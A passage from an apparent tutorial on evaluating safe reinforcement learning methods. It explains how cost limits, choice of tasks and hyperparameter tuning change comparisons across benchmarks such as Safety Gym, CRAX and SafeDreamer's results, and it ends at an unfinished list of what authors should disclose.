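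Some studies need a direct measure of success in addition to return. *OmniPiano* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robot hands to play the piano under safety limits. It reported return, cost and an F1 score, which is high only if the hands press the right keys and few wrong ones. CPO reduced cost without losing return or F1 when the limit applied to the range of joint movement, but when it applied to motor power, the safe methods reduced cost and the hands played worse.

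### How much a limit demands

A cost limit of 25 can be hard to meet on one task and trivial on another. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) studied this in the most detail in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which they revised in March 2026 as *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. The results below come from the revised version, which also recommends limits for each task.

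Spoor and colleagues took eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and trained PPO with a fixed penalty weight, using 25 weights between 0.1 and 10. They used ten seeds for each weight and 35 million steps for each run. Plotting return against cost for all the weights gives a curve, the frontier, that approximates the best return available at each level of cost. Its slope,

$$\frac{dR}{dC}$$

is their measure of how restrictive a limit is. Where the curve is steep, lowering the limit slightly sacrifices a lot of return. Where it is flat, a stricter limit sacrifices little.

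The slope varies within a task as well as between tasks:

- On PointCircle1, the curve is steep below a cost of about 20 and flat above it.
- On PointButton1, the slope is roughly constant.
- On Hopper, the curve is steep below about 25, flatter from 25 to 300, then steep again.

A comparison on PointCircle1 at a limit of 25 therefore falls on the flat part of the curve, where staying safe reduces return only slightly. Slopes are hard to compare between task types because returns are in the tens for navigation and in the thousands for locomotion. Spoor and colleagues also caution that a steep slope doesn't mean a task is hard to learn.

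They then compared methods at two limits per task. For the navigation tasks, the results for plain PPO-Lagrangian and PID-Lagrangian were as follows, with return first and cost second:

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian, limit 10 | PID-Lagrangian, limit 10 | PPO-Lagrangian, limit 25 | PID-Lagrangian, limit 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 42.43 / 9.61 | 41.30 / 4.10 | 41.80 / 19.94 | 46.10 / 23.37 |
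| PointGoal1 | 6.62 / 9.06 | 22.34 / 27.47 | 22.83 / 25.52 | 24.73 / 30.84 |
| PointButton1 | 0.47 / 7.78 | 3.83 / 15.56 | 5.59 / 26.73 | 5.41 / 24.85 |
| PointPush1 | 0.59 / 8.88 | 1.98 / 10.68 | 4.38 / 25.35 | 5.49 / 20.36 |

Raising the limit from 10 to 25 more than tripled PPO-Lagrangian's return on PointGoal1 and made almost no difference on PointCircle1.

The ranking also depends on the cost limit. If an agent that exceeds the limit ranks below one that meets it, PPO-Lagrangian beats PID-Lagrangian on all four tasks at a limit of 10. At a limit of 25, PID-Lagrangian wins on three, and on PointGoal1 neither method meets the limit. An author could therefore use the same results to recommend either method by reporting only one of the two limits.

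Some of these verdicts depend on small margins. On PointPush1, PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the cost limit of 25 by 0.35, with a standard deviation of 2.37 across seeds. Spoor and colleagues also tested PID-Lagrangian with only one group of settings, which turned off its response to how fast cost is changing. The table is stronger evidence that rankings depend on the limit than that either method is better at a particular limit.

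Some methods also won under the strict limit while barely doing the task. PPO-Lagrangian, for example, won on PointButton1 at a limit of 10 with a return of 0.47.

Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at limits from both steep and flat parts of its curve:

| Task | Recommended limits |
|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 20, 150 |
| PointGoal1 | 15, 40 |
| PointButton1 | 50, 150 |
| PointPush1 | 10, 50 |
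| Hopper | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | 5, 400 |

The customary limit of 25 isn't in the list, but authors still have good reason to include it, because it lets readers compare new results with old ones. They also need to check a high limit against an agent that ignores cost. In Ji and colleagues' results, plain PPO, which ignores cost, had a cost of 48.20 on PointGoal1, so it would have counted as safe at a limit of 50.

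### Sweeping the limit

Two other benchmarks include tests at several limits. One is HASARD, whose default limits Tomilin and colleagues chose by experiment to make the tasks challenging while leaving some margin for error. These limits therefore reflect how hard the tasks are for current methods rather than how much harm would be acceptable. When they trained PPO-Lagrangian on the easiest level with a higher and a lower limit, it stayed within each limit, and stricter limits gave lower returns. In some tasks, the change in return was out of proportion to the change in the limit.

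Xu and colleagues found a less orderly pattern in OmniPiano. They trained CPO and another constrained method, CUP, to play with four hands at motor power limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144, using three seeds. CPO played better at the two looser limits than at the two stricter ones. But CUP had its lowest final F1 score at the loosest limit, and both methods ended training above the strictest limit. We can't assume that a method would have done better with a looser limit, or that it could have met a stricter one.

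Sweeps are only informative if all the methods are trained to the same limits. Latyshev and colleagues trained their own method to a limit of 0 but gave the baselines looser limits, which allowed them more cost. A reader therefore can't tell how low the baselines' costs would have been with a limit of 0.

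## Choosing and leaving out tasks

In 2019, Ray and colleagues trained five methods on all 18 of Safety Gym's constrained tasks and averaged the same runs over several sets of tasks. Only the set of tasks changes between these averages, so they show how much the choice of tasks can change a result. The scores are too old to show which method is best today.

Their safety score, the normalised violation, is a method's excess over the cost limit divided by PPO's excess on the same task. The score is 0 for a method within the limit and 1 for a method that exceeds the limit by as much as PPO does. PPO's normalised return is also 1.

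| Slate | CPO, return | CPO, violation | TRPO, violation | TRPO-Lagrangian, return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point (6 tasks) | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.975 | 0.565 |
| Car (6 tasks) | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.909 | 0.374 |
| Doggo (6 tasks) | 0.552 | 1.065 | 1.513 | 0.054 |
| All 18 tasks | 0.784 | 0.593 | 1.132 | 0.331 |

Each robot has six tasks, so the average over all 18 is the mean of the three robot averages. For CPO's violation, that is

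$$\frac{0.353 + 0.361 + 1.065}{3} = 0.593$$

Without Doggo, it would be

$$\frac{0.353 + 0.361}{2} = 0.357$$

Leaving out one robot would cut CPO's violation by 40 per cent. It would also raise TRPO-Lagrangian's return from 0.331 to about 0.47, the mean of 0.565 and 0.374. TRPO's violation would fall from 1.132 to 0.942, making TRPO look safer than PPO instead of less safe.

The Doggo robot must learn to walk before it can do anything else. PPO and TRPO trained it to walk, but the constrained methods struggled. PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.0 on the Doggo tasks and a violation of only 0.021, compared with 0.054 on the Point tasks, presumably because a robot that can't walk rarely reaches a hazard. Including Doggo therefore makes PPO-Lagrangian look slightly safer and CPO much less safe.

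The difficulty of the chosen tasks also affects how safe a method appears. CPO's violation was 0.757 on the nine level 1 tasks and 0.428 on the nine level 2 tasks, which have more hazards. PPO's cost was much higher at level 2, so any given excess cost is a smaller share of PPO's excess there. The lower violation therefore probably doesn't mean that CPO did less harm on the harder tasks.

### The six-task slate SG6

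Ray and colleagues recommended a smaller set of tasks, SG6, for researchers with little computing power. It consists of PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointButton1, PointPush1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1, so every robot, task type and level appears at least once.

Running SG6 instead of all 18 tasks cuts the number of training steps by about four-fifths. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps per task and Doggo for 100 million, so one seed takes 12 × 10 + 6 × 100 = 720 million steps on all 18 tasks and 5 × 10 + 100 = 150 million on SG6. Doggo accounts for five-sixths of the steps in the full set, which gives researchers a strong reason to drop it that is unrelated to its scores.

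| Method | Return, all 18 | Return, SG6 | Violation, all 18 | Violation, SG6 | Cost rate, all 18 | Cost rate, SG6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240 | 0.380 | 0.026 | 0.056 | 0.245 | 0.323 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.565 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.265 | 0.322 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 1.021 | 0.593 | 0.573 | 0.646 | 0.677 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.211 | 1.132 | 1.030 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

Every method has a higher return on SG6 than on the full set. Four of SG6's six tasks use Point, the easiest robot to control, compared with a third of the full set. Five of the six are at level 1, compared with half. The mix of robots explains about half of TRPO-Lagrangian's gain, from 0.331 on the full set to 0.565 on SG6. Counting its full-set average for Point four times and those for Car and Doggo once each gives 0.448. The rest of the gain comes from which tasks SG6 includes for each robot.

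The choice of tasks also changes how TRPO-Lagrangian ranks against PPO-Lagrangian. On SG6, TRPO-Lagrangian has a higher return and a lower cost rate, although the cost rates differ by only 0.001. Across all 18 tasks, it has both a higher return and a higher cost rate, so neither method ranks above the other.

SG6 still has an advantage over a set of tasks that authors choose themselves. Ray and colleagues published it before later methods were developed, so nobody could have picked its tasks to favor those methods.

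### SafeDreamer's five tasks

*Safe DreamerV3* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presented a method that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to predict the reward and cost of possible actions. A later version of the paper renames the method SafeDreamer and reports that, on five tasks with camera images, the method earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier method of the same kind, with 94.3 per cent less cost.

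An appendix names the five tasks: PointGoal1, PointGoal2, PointPush1, PointButton1 and CarGoal1. These are the SG6 tasks except DoggoGoal1, the only one with a legged robot. No reason was found for leaving it out. Four of the five authors also worked on Safety-Gymnasium, which has two legged robots, so they knew such tasks existed.

Computing time may be why Huang and colleagues left out DoggoGoal1, but it is a weaker reason here than in Safety Gym. They trained for 2 million steps per task, so DoggoGoal1 would have added a fifth to their total steps, whereas it triples the total in SG6. They may also have expected Doggo to learn too little in 2 million steps. They were willing to run extra tests, since their appendices include a Racecar robot and three other driving tests. But none of these involves walking, so the 94.3 per cent is evidence only about robots that roll or slide.

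SafeDreamer had a cost limit of 2 on the camera tasks. LAMBDA's usual limit is 25, but Huang and colleagues lowered it to 2 and did the same for their other constrained baselines. The 94.3 per cent figure therefore compares methods with the same stated limit.

The limits may still have differed in effect. The version of SafeDreamer behind the claim predicts costs 15 steps ahead and, when it updates its penalty, compares the limit with the sum of those costs rather than their average. The sum is 15 times the average, so a limit of 2 on the sum is as strict as a limit of about 0.13 on the average. Huang and colleagues chose the sum because it brought the cost closer to zero. They don't state whether LAMBDA uses a sum or an average, so a reader can't tell how much of the gap comes from this choice.

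PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 were also run with sensor readings in place of images. In those runs the stated limits did differ, with 0 for SafeDreamer and 2 for the constrained baselines.

### SafeDreamer on legged robots

In 2025, Latyshev and colleagues compared SafeDreamer with their own method, SPOWL, on all of SG6 and on AntGoal1, which uses another four-legged robot. Every method had 5 million steps and received sensor readings. The table lists return, then cost. The TD-MPC2 agent ignores cost.

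| Task | SafeDreamer | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
| PointGoal2 | 5.2 / 0 | 13.7 / 4.8 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
| PointPush1 | 12.5 / 7.3 | 18.7 / 1.8 | 20.8 / 34.2 |
| PointButton1 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 |
| CarGoal1 | 6.6 / 0 | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
| DoggoGoal1 | 1.1 / 0 | 19.0 / 0.3 | 27.9 / 72.6 |
| AntGoal1 | 0.2 / 0 | 38.9 / 2.0 | 61.0 / 70.9 |

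SafeDreamer learned almost nothing on the two tasks with legged robots, and its cost on them was 0. Its average cost in this table is 3.58 over the five tasks from its own paper and 2.56 over all seven tasks. A reader who looked only at average cost would conclude that SafeDreamer is safer when the legged robots are included, even though it fails on those tasks.

SafeDreamer's failure on AntGoal1 was partly technical. Latyshev and colleagues explain that it couldn't begin collecting data because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps, and an Ant episode can end sooner. Yet their table lists a cost rate of 0.0218 for SafeDreamer on this task, which a method without training data couldn't have. The audit form entry for this result should be "conflict".

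These results are weaker evidence against SafeDreamer than they look. Its developers based their main claim on camera images, and 5 million steps is a twentieth of what Doggo had in Safety Gym. The constrained methods PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and CVPO also had a return of 0 on DoggoGoal1, although the paper's text lists it among the tasks that such methods learned. SPOWL and TD-MPC2 did learn it, so 5 million steps was enough for some methods.

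Adding a task can bias a comparison as much as leaving one out. Latyshev and colleagues don't explain why they added AntGoal1, a task where their method did well and its closest rival couldn't run.

### CRAX by level and by type of task

Tomilin and colleagues tested eight methods on CRAX's eight tasks at all three levels. A method wins a task if it has the highest return among those that stay within the cost limit. The table covers five of the methods, including CRPO, which takes a step to raise reward when cost is within the limit and to lower cost otherwise.

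| Method | Safe tasks, level 1 | Safe tasks, level 2 | Safe tasks, level 3 | Wins, levels 1 / 2 / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 2 / 0 / 0 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 8 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 0 / 0 / 1 |
| P3O | 5 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 2 / 3 / 3 |
| FOCOPS | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 1 / 2 / 3 |
| CRPO | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 1 / 2 / 0 |

Of the five methods, PID-Lagrangian is safe on the most tasks at level 1 and the fewest at level 2, and it ties for second at level 3. The drop at level 2 is less serious than it sounds, because the method exceeded the limit by 0.2 to 1.5 on the four tasks it failed.

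Which method wins depends even more on the type of task. Four of the CRAX tasks involve walking: keeping to a speed limit, crouching under a low ceiling, stepping around hazards, and walking with some feet off the ground. The other four use a rolling robot or a fixed arm. Each task has three levels, so each group has 12 results.

| Method | Wins without walking (of 12) | Wins with walking (of 12) |
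|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 6 | 0 |
| P3O | 1 | 7 |

An author who used only the walking tasks would recommend P3O, and one who used only the other tasks would recommend FOCOPS. Both could defend their choice of tasks, because papers often specialise in one kind of robot, but neither could claim that their method is better in general.

Some tasks hardly test safety. At level 1, plain PPO stays within the limit on Humanoid Height (the low ceiling) and Walker Pathway (the hazards underfoot), as does every method in the comparison. Leaving out these two tasks would lower P3O's share of safe level 1 tasks from 62 per cent to 50 per cent, or three of six.

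### Reasons for leaving a task out

Nobody can test every method on every task, and some omissions improve a comparison. An author may reasonably leave out a task for any of these reasons:

- The method can't run there. A method that needs long episodes has no meaningful score on a task where episodes end early. The omission is fair, but it is also a limitation of the method and belongs in the results.
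- The task is faulty, or doesn't test safety. The evidence should come from something other than the new method's score, such as a bug in the simulator or an unconstrained agent that never exceeds the limit. Repairing the task is better where possible, as Ji and colleagues did with the shaking Point and Car robots.
- The full set costs too much to run. In that case authors should fix the slate before they train anything, or use a published one such as SG6.

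Choosing which tasks to report after seeing the results can make a method look better than it is, even when the authors don't intend to mislead. Suppose two methods are equally good, so each has an even chance of winning any task. If the authors fix five tasks in advance, their method wins at least four of them with probability 6/32, or 19 per cent. If they run six tasks and then drop one that they lost, their chance of reporting at least four wins out of five nearly doubles, to 22/64, or 34 per cent.

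A results table looks the same whether the researchers chose the tasks before or after training. An auditor therefore usually can't prove that they chose tasks based on the results, and shouldn't allege it just because a task is missing. A dated list of planned tasks, posted before the experiments, would show whether the reported tasks match the plan.

Authors can also leave out tasks after seeing results and say so. When Tomilin and colleagues trained agents on camera images, they plotted only three of CRAX's eight tasks. They stated that no method, including PPO, learned a meaningful policy on the other five, and concluded that most of the suite remains unsolved from images. They left out the same tasks for every method, and readers know what happened on them.

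### Checking a task slate

Four checks catch most of these problems, and authors can run all of them on results they already have.

1. Name every available task. "Five tasks from Safety-Gymnasium" leaves a reader to work out what is missing. In CRAX, most tasks allow a choice of robot, and Tomilin and colleagues print a grid of tasks and robots with the tested combinations starred.
2. Give a reason for each omission. One reason can cover a group, such as all tasks with legged robots.
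3. Count failures to run, and failures to learn, as failures. A task should count as safely solved only if the agent also earned some minimum return, which the authors set in advance.
4. Recompute the result with each task left out in turn. If the ranking changes, the claim depends on that task, and the authors should say so.

The third check greatly changes the comparison between SafeDreamer and SPOWL. Both have a cost of 2 or less on five of the seven tasks. If a task must also have a return of at least 10 per cent of TD-MPC2's to count, SPOWL still has five but SafeDreamer has only two. The 10 per cent threshold is arbitrary, but SafeDreamer's returns on the three tasks it loses are all below 4 per cent of TD-MPC2's, so a threshold of 4 per cent would give the same counts.

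In the same comparison, leaving out a single task can change which method has the lower average cost. Over all seven tasks, SPOWL averages 2.40 and SafeDreamer 2.56. Without PointGoal1, SPOWL averages 2.55 and SafeDreamer 1.27, and leaving out PointPush1 also reverses the order. SPOWL has the higher return on every task, so its average return stays higher whichever tasks are left out.

In CRAX, P3O leads FOCOPS eight wins to six across all tasks and levels. Three of P3O's wins come from Spider Lift, in which a six-legged robot has to walk without putting certain feet down. Without that task, FOCOPS leads six to five. Leaving out Humanoid Height instead produces a tie, and leaving out any other single task keeps P3O ahead.

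P3O's level 3 win on Spider Lift shouldn't count. Its return was 0.1, while the other safe methods had 0.0 and plain PPO, which broke the limit, had 15.6. None of the safe methods had learned to walk. Without that win, P3O leads FOCOPS by seven to six overall, and FOCOPS leads by three to two at level 3, where the two had been tied.

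## Tuning the methods and changing settings by task

FOCOPS won only one task at level 1 of CRAX, Point Push, in which a rolling robot pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. With the original settings, FOCOPS looked much better than PPO-Lagrangian on this task, with a return of 64.3 against 26.6, and both stayed within the cost limit. Tomilin and colleagues had taken most of these settings from Brax, a physics simulator whose developers chose them for training robots to run, with no safety limit. When Tomilin and colleagues changed one of the settings, PPO-Lagrangian's return rose to about 81 and its cost hardly changed.

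Hyperparameters are settings that researchers fix before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the policy. Tuning them means training with several values and keeping the best.

### The CRAX sweeps

Tomilin and colleagues tuned on three level 1 tasks: Point Goal, Point Push and Reacher Reach, in which a robot arm reaches for a target. They varied one setting at a time, with three seeds for each value. They trained for 300 million steps when varying general RL settings and for 500 million when varying the settings specific to each safety method.

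The change that mattered most was to PPO's clip, which limits how far one update can shift the probability of an action. At a clip of 0.3, PPO gains nothing by moving a probability more than 30 per cent from its old value. At 0.1, it gains nothing beyond 10 per cent. These are the results on Point Push, with return first and cost second:

| Method | Clip 0.3 (default) | Clip 0.2 | Clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
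| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 / 24.6 | 74.7 / 25.1 | 81.2 / 24.9 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 31.4 / 25.2 | 75.3 / 24.9 | 81.4 / 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 / 25.3 | 66.7 / 25.4 | 82.1 / 25.9 |

FOCOPS, which doesn't use a clip, had a return of 50.3 at its default settings in the same sweep and 71.2 at its best setting in the longer one, so all three methods overtake it. Three seeds is a small sample, but all three methods improve at each step from 0.3 to 0.1, so a fluke is unlikely.

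A baseline can therefore meet the cost limit and still look poor because nobody tuned it. A reader who saw only the default results would probably attribute PPO-Lagrangian's low return to its safety mechanism, but the cause was the clip setting, which has nothing to do with safety. Even plain PPO had a return of only 64.5 on this task at the default clip.

Giving every method the same hyperparameter value can also favor some methods over others. The entropy coefficient, for example, sets the size of a bonus for keeping actions varied. On Point Push, raising it from 0.005 to 0.02 lifted the three PPO-based methods to returns of 70 to 75 but cut FOCOPS from 50.3 to 29.3, moving FOCOPS from first place to last.

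Changing the settings affected cost much less than return. On Point Goal and Point Push, PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian and FOCOPS exceeded the cost limit by more than 1.5 in only one configuration. This is probably because these methods adjust their penalty as they train, whereas Spoor and colleagues used fixed weights to get different costs. But on Reacher Reach, PPO-Lagrangian's cost reached 32.0 with no entropy bonus, and P3O's reached 49.8 with a low learning rate.

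Whether PPO-Sauté produced a safe agent depended on its tuning. The method tells the agent how much of its cost budget remains and discounts that amount over time. With a discount of 0.95, costs on the three tasks ranged from 84 to 102. With 0.999, the agent met the cost limit on all three, but its return was negative on Point Goal and Point Push. Tomilin and colleagues tried five configurations, and none gave both a safe cost and a positive return on either of those two tasks, so the low score doesn't seem to come from a single badly chosen value.

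### Three practices

Authors handle settings in three ways, and each supports a different claim.

| Practice | What the results can support | What they can't support |
|---|---|---|
| One setting for all tasks | The method works across these tasks without retuning | The method has reached its best score on each task |
| Settings changed by task | The method can reach these scores if someone tunes it for each task | The method will do as well on a new task with no tuning |
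| More tuning for the new method than for its baselines | The tuned method beats these baselines as configured | The new method is better than its baselines |

Using one setting for every task is the strongest evidence that a method is easy to use, but only if the researchers chose that setting before seeing the test results or by tuning on other tasks. If they tried 50 settings on the test tasks and kept the one with the best average, they still tuned on the test tasks.

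A paper can combine these practices, for example by changing the new method's settings by task and leaving a baseline at its published ones.

### Settings that change by task

In their October 2026 paper on diffusion policies, Simsir and colleagues used two configurations of their SAC-Lagrangian baseline. The learning rate of the actor, the network that chooses actions, was 0.000005 on the two Goal tasks and 60 times higher, 0.0003, on the velocity and Circle tasks. The configurations also differed in network size, exploration and the multiplier's learning rate.

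They did this because existing safe RL code uses the slow actor for Goal tasks, and they checked that it was necessary. When they raised the rate to 0.0003 on PointGoal1, the return fell to about zero, so using the faster actor everywhere would have made SAC-Lagrangian look useless on that task. Changing the setting by task gave the baseline a fairer chance, but it also means the results don't show how well one configuration of SAC-Lagrangian handles all ten tasks.

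Simsir and colleagues tuned five settings of their own method by task. The step size that controls how fast the safety penalty adapts transferred least well between tasks, ranging from 0.002 on Hopper to 0.12 on Humanoid. They explain that the right step size depends on how far the agent exceeds its limit, which varies by task. On Swimmer, episodes never end early, so the penalty gets fewer updates and needs larger ones.

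These are good reasons to change the setting. A prospective user can also learn from them that the method will probably need tuning on a new task, which the return and cost alone would not show.

### Unequal tuning

The baselines in the same paper received different amounts of tuning:

- PPO-Lagrangian had its published settings, with no tuning by task. Its navigation runs were shortened only to match the 3 million steps of the other methods.
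- CAL, another constrained method based on SAC, kept its published settings on the Goal tasks. On the Circle tasks, the researchers retuned its underlying SAC settings, because the original experiments had used fixed layouts.
- RESPO, which aims for zero cost, had four settings tuned on selected tasks.

The appendix lists the chosen values but not the search ranges or numbers of trials, so a reader can't tell how much the tuning effort differed. The paper does at least report which methods were tuned.

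Tuning effort affects the comparison because the best of many trials tends to score higher than the best of a few. Suppose two methods are equally good, and every trial's score is an independent draw from the same distribution. If researchers run 20 trials of their own method and five of the baseline, each of the 25 trials is equally likely to score highest, so their method wins with probability 20/25, or 80 per cent. If they run only one trial of the baseline, the probability rises to 20/21, or about 95 per cent.

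The problem is old in safe RL. In 2019, Ray and colleagues tuned the Safety Gym baselines by hand to get reasonable performance and warned readers not to treat the results as the best each type of algorithm could do. They concluded that the suite needed stronger or better-tuned algorithms.

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, showed how much tuning could improve a baseline. They tuned PID-Lagrangian by trying four values for its response to accumulated violations and six for its response to the current violation. The best of those six ranged from 0.05 on CarGoal1 to 5 on PointButton1. The next table compares two of their results with the PID-Lagrangian scores that Ji and colleagues published in 2023.

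| Task | Tuned by Sootla and colleagues, return / cost | Ji and colleagues, return / cost |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 26.23 / 25.55 | 8.15 / 26.31 |
| PointButton1 | 10.50 / 23.98 | −0.12 / 20.88 |

On PointButton1, the robot accomplished nothing in one paper but pressed buttons successfully in the other, with a cost still under 25. Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because Ji and colleagues had modified the Point robot and trained for 10 million steps. Sootla and colleagues probably trained for longer, since their own method needed about 32 million steps to reach its final cost limit.

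That method, Simmer, starts training with a cost limit of 10 and raises it to 25 in stages. Sootla and colleagues tuned both Simmer and PID-Lagrangian, so the comparison between them is informative. Simmer had no advantage in return on PointGoal1 (25.24 against 26.23), but its cost rate was lower (0.0177 against 0.0251). Against an untuned PID-Lagrangian, Simmer might have appeared to improve return too. The comparison with CPO and the other Lagrangian baselines is weaker, because Sootla and colleagues used the default settings for these unless they stated otherwise.

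The largest recent study of tuning is in offline learning and doesn't involve safety limits. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained ten algorithms on 114 sets of recorded episodes, running most of them about 200 times per dataset. They compared the tuned results with reruns of the original code at its published or closest available settings. On the 49 datasets common to both, the algorithm IQL overtook the algorithm BCQ after tuning. Simple imitation of the recorded actions, which often ranks near the bottom of published tables, became much more competitive. The importance of the learning rate varied substantially between datasets, so advice about which settings to tune may not carry over from one task to the next.

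### Measuring sensitivity

Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a way to measure how much a method depends on tuning by task. They first put the scores for each task on a common scale. Write $\Gamma(e,h)$ for the scaled score of setting $h$ on task $e$, and $N$ for the number of tasks. The sensitivity is

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{N}\sum_e \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{N}\sum_e \Gamma(e,h)$$

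The left-hand term is the average score when each task gets its own best setting, and the right-hand term is the average score when all tasks share the best single setting. Tuning by task adds the difference between them to the average score.

The CRAX results for the entropy coefficient are a small example. The table scales the returns on each task so that the lowest among the six configurations is 0 and the highest is 1. Adkins and colleagues used a scale less affected by extreme values, and measured average return over training instead of final return.

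| Method | Entropy coefficient | Point Goal | Point Push | Reacher Reach | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 0 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| FOCOPS | 0.005 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| FOCOPS | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.005 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.02 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

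The best coefficient for FOCOPS is 0 on Point Goal and Point Push but 0.005 on Reacher Reach. FOCOPS averages 0.90 with the best coefficient for each task and 0.85 with 0.005 on every task, so its sensitivity is 0.05. PPO-Lagrangian does best with 0.02 on every task, so tuning it by task does not raise its average, and its sensitivity is 0.

PPO-Lagrangian doesn't work well at every value, however. At the default of 0.005, its average is only 0.31. Someone has to find a good value once, and that value then works on all three tasks. Tomilin and colleagues use "sensitive" in a different sense when they describe FOCOPS as the least sensitive method, meaning that its return usually changes little when its settings change. That sense matters to a user who can't tune at all, while $\Phi$ matters to a user who can tune once and then reuse the setting.

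The formula also leaves out cost. With a coefficient of 0, FOCOPS had a cost of 26.4 on Point Push, which is over the limit. If that result were scored as zero for being unsafe, the sensitivity of FOCOPS would fall from 0.05 to 0.04. Researchers who report $\Phi$ need to say how they score settings that exceed the limit.

Adkins and colleagues applied the measure to variants of PPO that rescale its inputs or learning signals, using more than 4.3 million training runs. The variants that improved PPO's tuned performance also made it more sensitive to its settings. Adkins and colleagues suggest that some apparent improvements in algorithms may come from a greater reliance on tuning. Their second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, counts how many settings someone has to tune to get close to the best performance.

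### Violations during tuning

Tuning carries a risk in safe RL that it doesn't in ordinary RL, because each trial is a training run in which the agent may do harm. The cost rate, as Ray and colleagues defined it, covers only one training run, so it leaves out every violation in the runs used to choose the settings.

Suppose an author tries 20 settings for 10 million steps each, with an average cost rate of 0.040 because some settings are bad. The final run also takes 10 million steps and has a cost rate of 0.025, which exactly meets the usual standard. The totals are

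$$20 \times 10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.040 = 8{,}000{,}000 \quad\text{and}\quad 10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.025 = 250{,}000$$

Finding and training this agent incurred 33 times the cost that the paper reports. Including the tuning runs would raise the cost rate only to 0.039, because those runs add steps as well as cost. Authors therefore need to report the total cost of tuning as well as the rate.

CRAX tested 11 configurations of PPO-Lagrangian's general settings on each task, with three seeds per configuration and 300 million steps per seed. This search used 9.9 billion steps per task, about twice the 5 billion in the ten runs behind the main result.

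In *Position*, a paper from the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues argue more generally against this kind of search. They study continual reinforcement learning, in which an agent never stops learning. Researchers commonly test each setting for the agent's full lifetime in the environment where they will later report results, a practice the paper calls lifetime tuning. On Atari games, for instance, they may try every setting for 200 million frames and then report performance over the same number of frames.

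In their experiments with DQN and SAC, all the algorithms succeeded equally with lifetime tuning, so it couldn't identify the ones suited to continual learning. When they limited tuning to a fraction of the lifetime, recent continual learning algorithms beat the standard ones. They didn't test cost limits, but the argument seems even stronger for a robot that learns in the real world, because nobody can let 20 versions of it cause damage to find a setting for the next one.

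If an author presents a low cost rate as evidence that a method could learn safely in the real world, the tuning runs count too, unless the author can show that settings found in a simulator also work there. Violations during tuning in a simulator hurt nobody, but that is no reason to leave them out, because violations in a simulated final training run hurt nobody either.

### Choosing the winning setting

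In ordinary RL, the best setting is the one with the highest return. In safe RL, the setting with the highest return may break the cost limit, and the author needs a rule for what to do then. The general sweep for P3O on Point Push shows how much depends on it:

| Rule | Chosen change from the defaults | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest return with cost below 25 | No entropy bonus | 9.8 | 24.6 |
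| Highest return with cost of 25.0 or less | A different way of weighting future rewards | 38.0 | 25.0 |
| Highest return with cost of 26 or less | Clip of 0.1 | 82.1 | 25.9 |

P3O's tuned return could be 9.8, 38.0 or 82.1, depending on the rule used to choose the setting. The strictest rule picks the setting with a return of 9.8 over the default, which has a return of 34.0, because the default slightly exceeds the cost limit. With three seeds, a difference in cost of less than 1 may well be chance, so a small tolerance is reasonable during tuning. The tolerance should be the same for every method, and the final policy should still have to meet the actual limit.

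Another option is a score that combines return and cost. Sauer (2025), in *Classification and Analysis of Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a master's thesis, used one that for positive returns is

$$S = J_r \times \min\left(1, \frac{d}{J_c}\right) + \min(0,\; d - J_c)$$

A setting scores its full return unless it exceeds the limit, in which case it loses part of that return and a further amount equal to the excess. On the P3O results, a clip of 0.1 would score highest.

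The score can also rank an unsafe setting above a safe one. In Sauer's navigation tasks, an episode ended at the first violation, so the episode cost was the probability of a violation, and the limit was 0.394. A setting with a return of 20 and a cost of 0.39 scores 20. One with a return of 30 and a cost of 0.50 scores 23.5, so it ranks higher even though half of its episodes end in a violation. Ray and colleagues' ranking would put the safe setting first.

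Luck can also affect which settings are chosen when each is run with only a few seeds. On Reacher Reach, P3O's default settings had a return of 31.4 with three seeds in the longer CRAX sweep, but 98.6 with ten seeds in the main results. An author who picked settings from the sweep could easily have rejected the defaults.

### What authors need to disclose

Sauer's thesis is a useful model because it documents most of the search. Authors need to state the following, for their own method and for each baseline:

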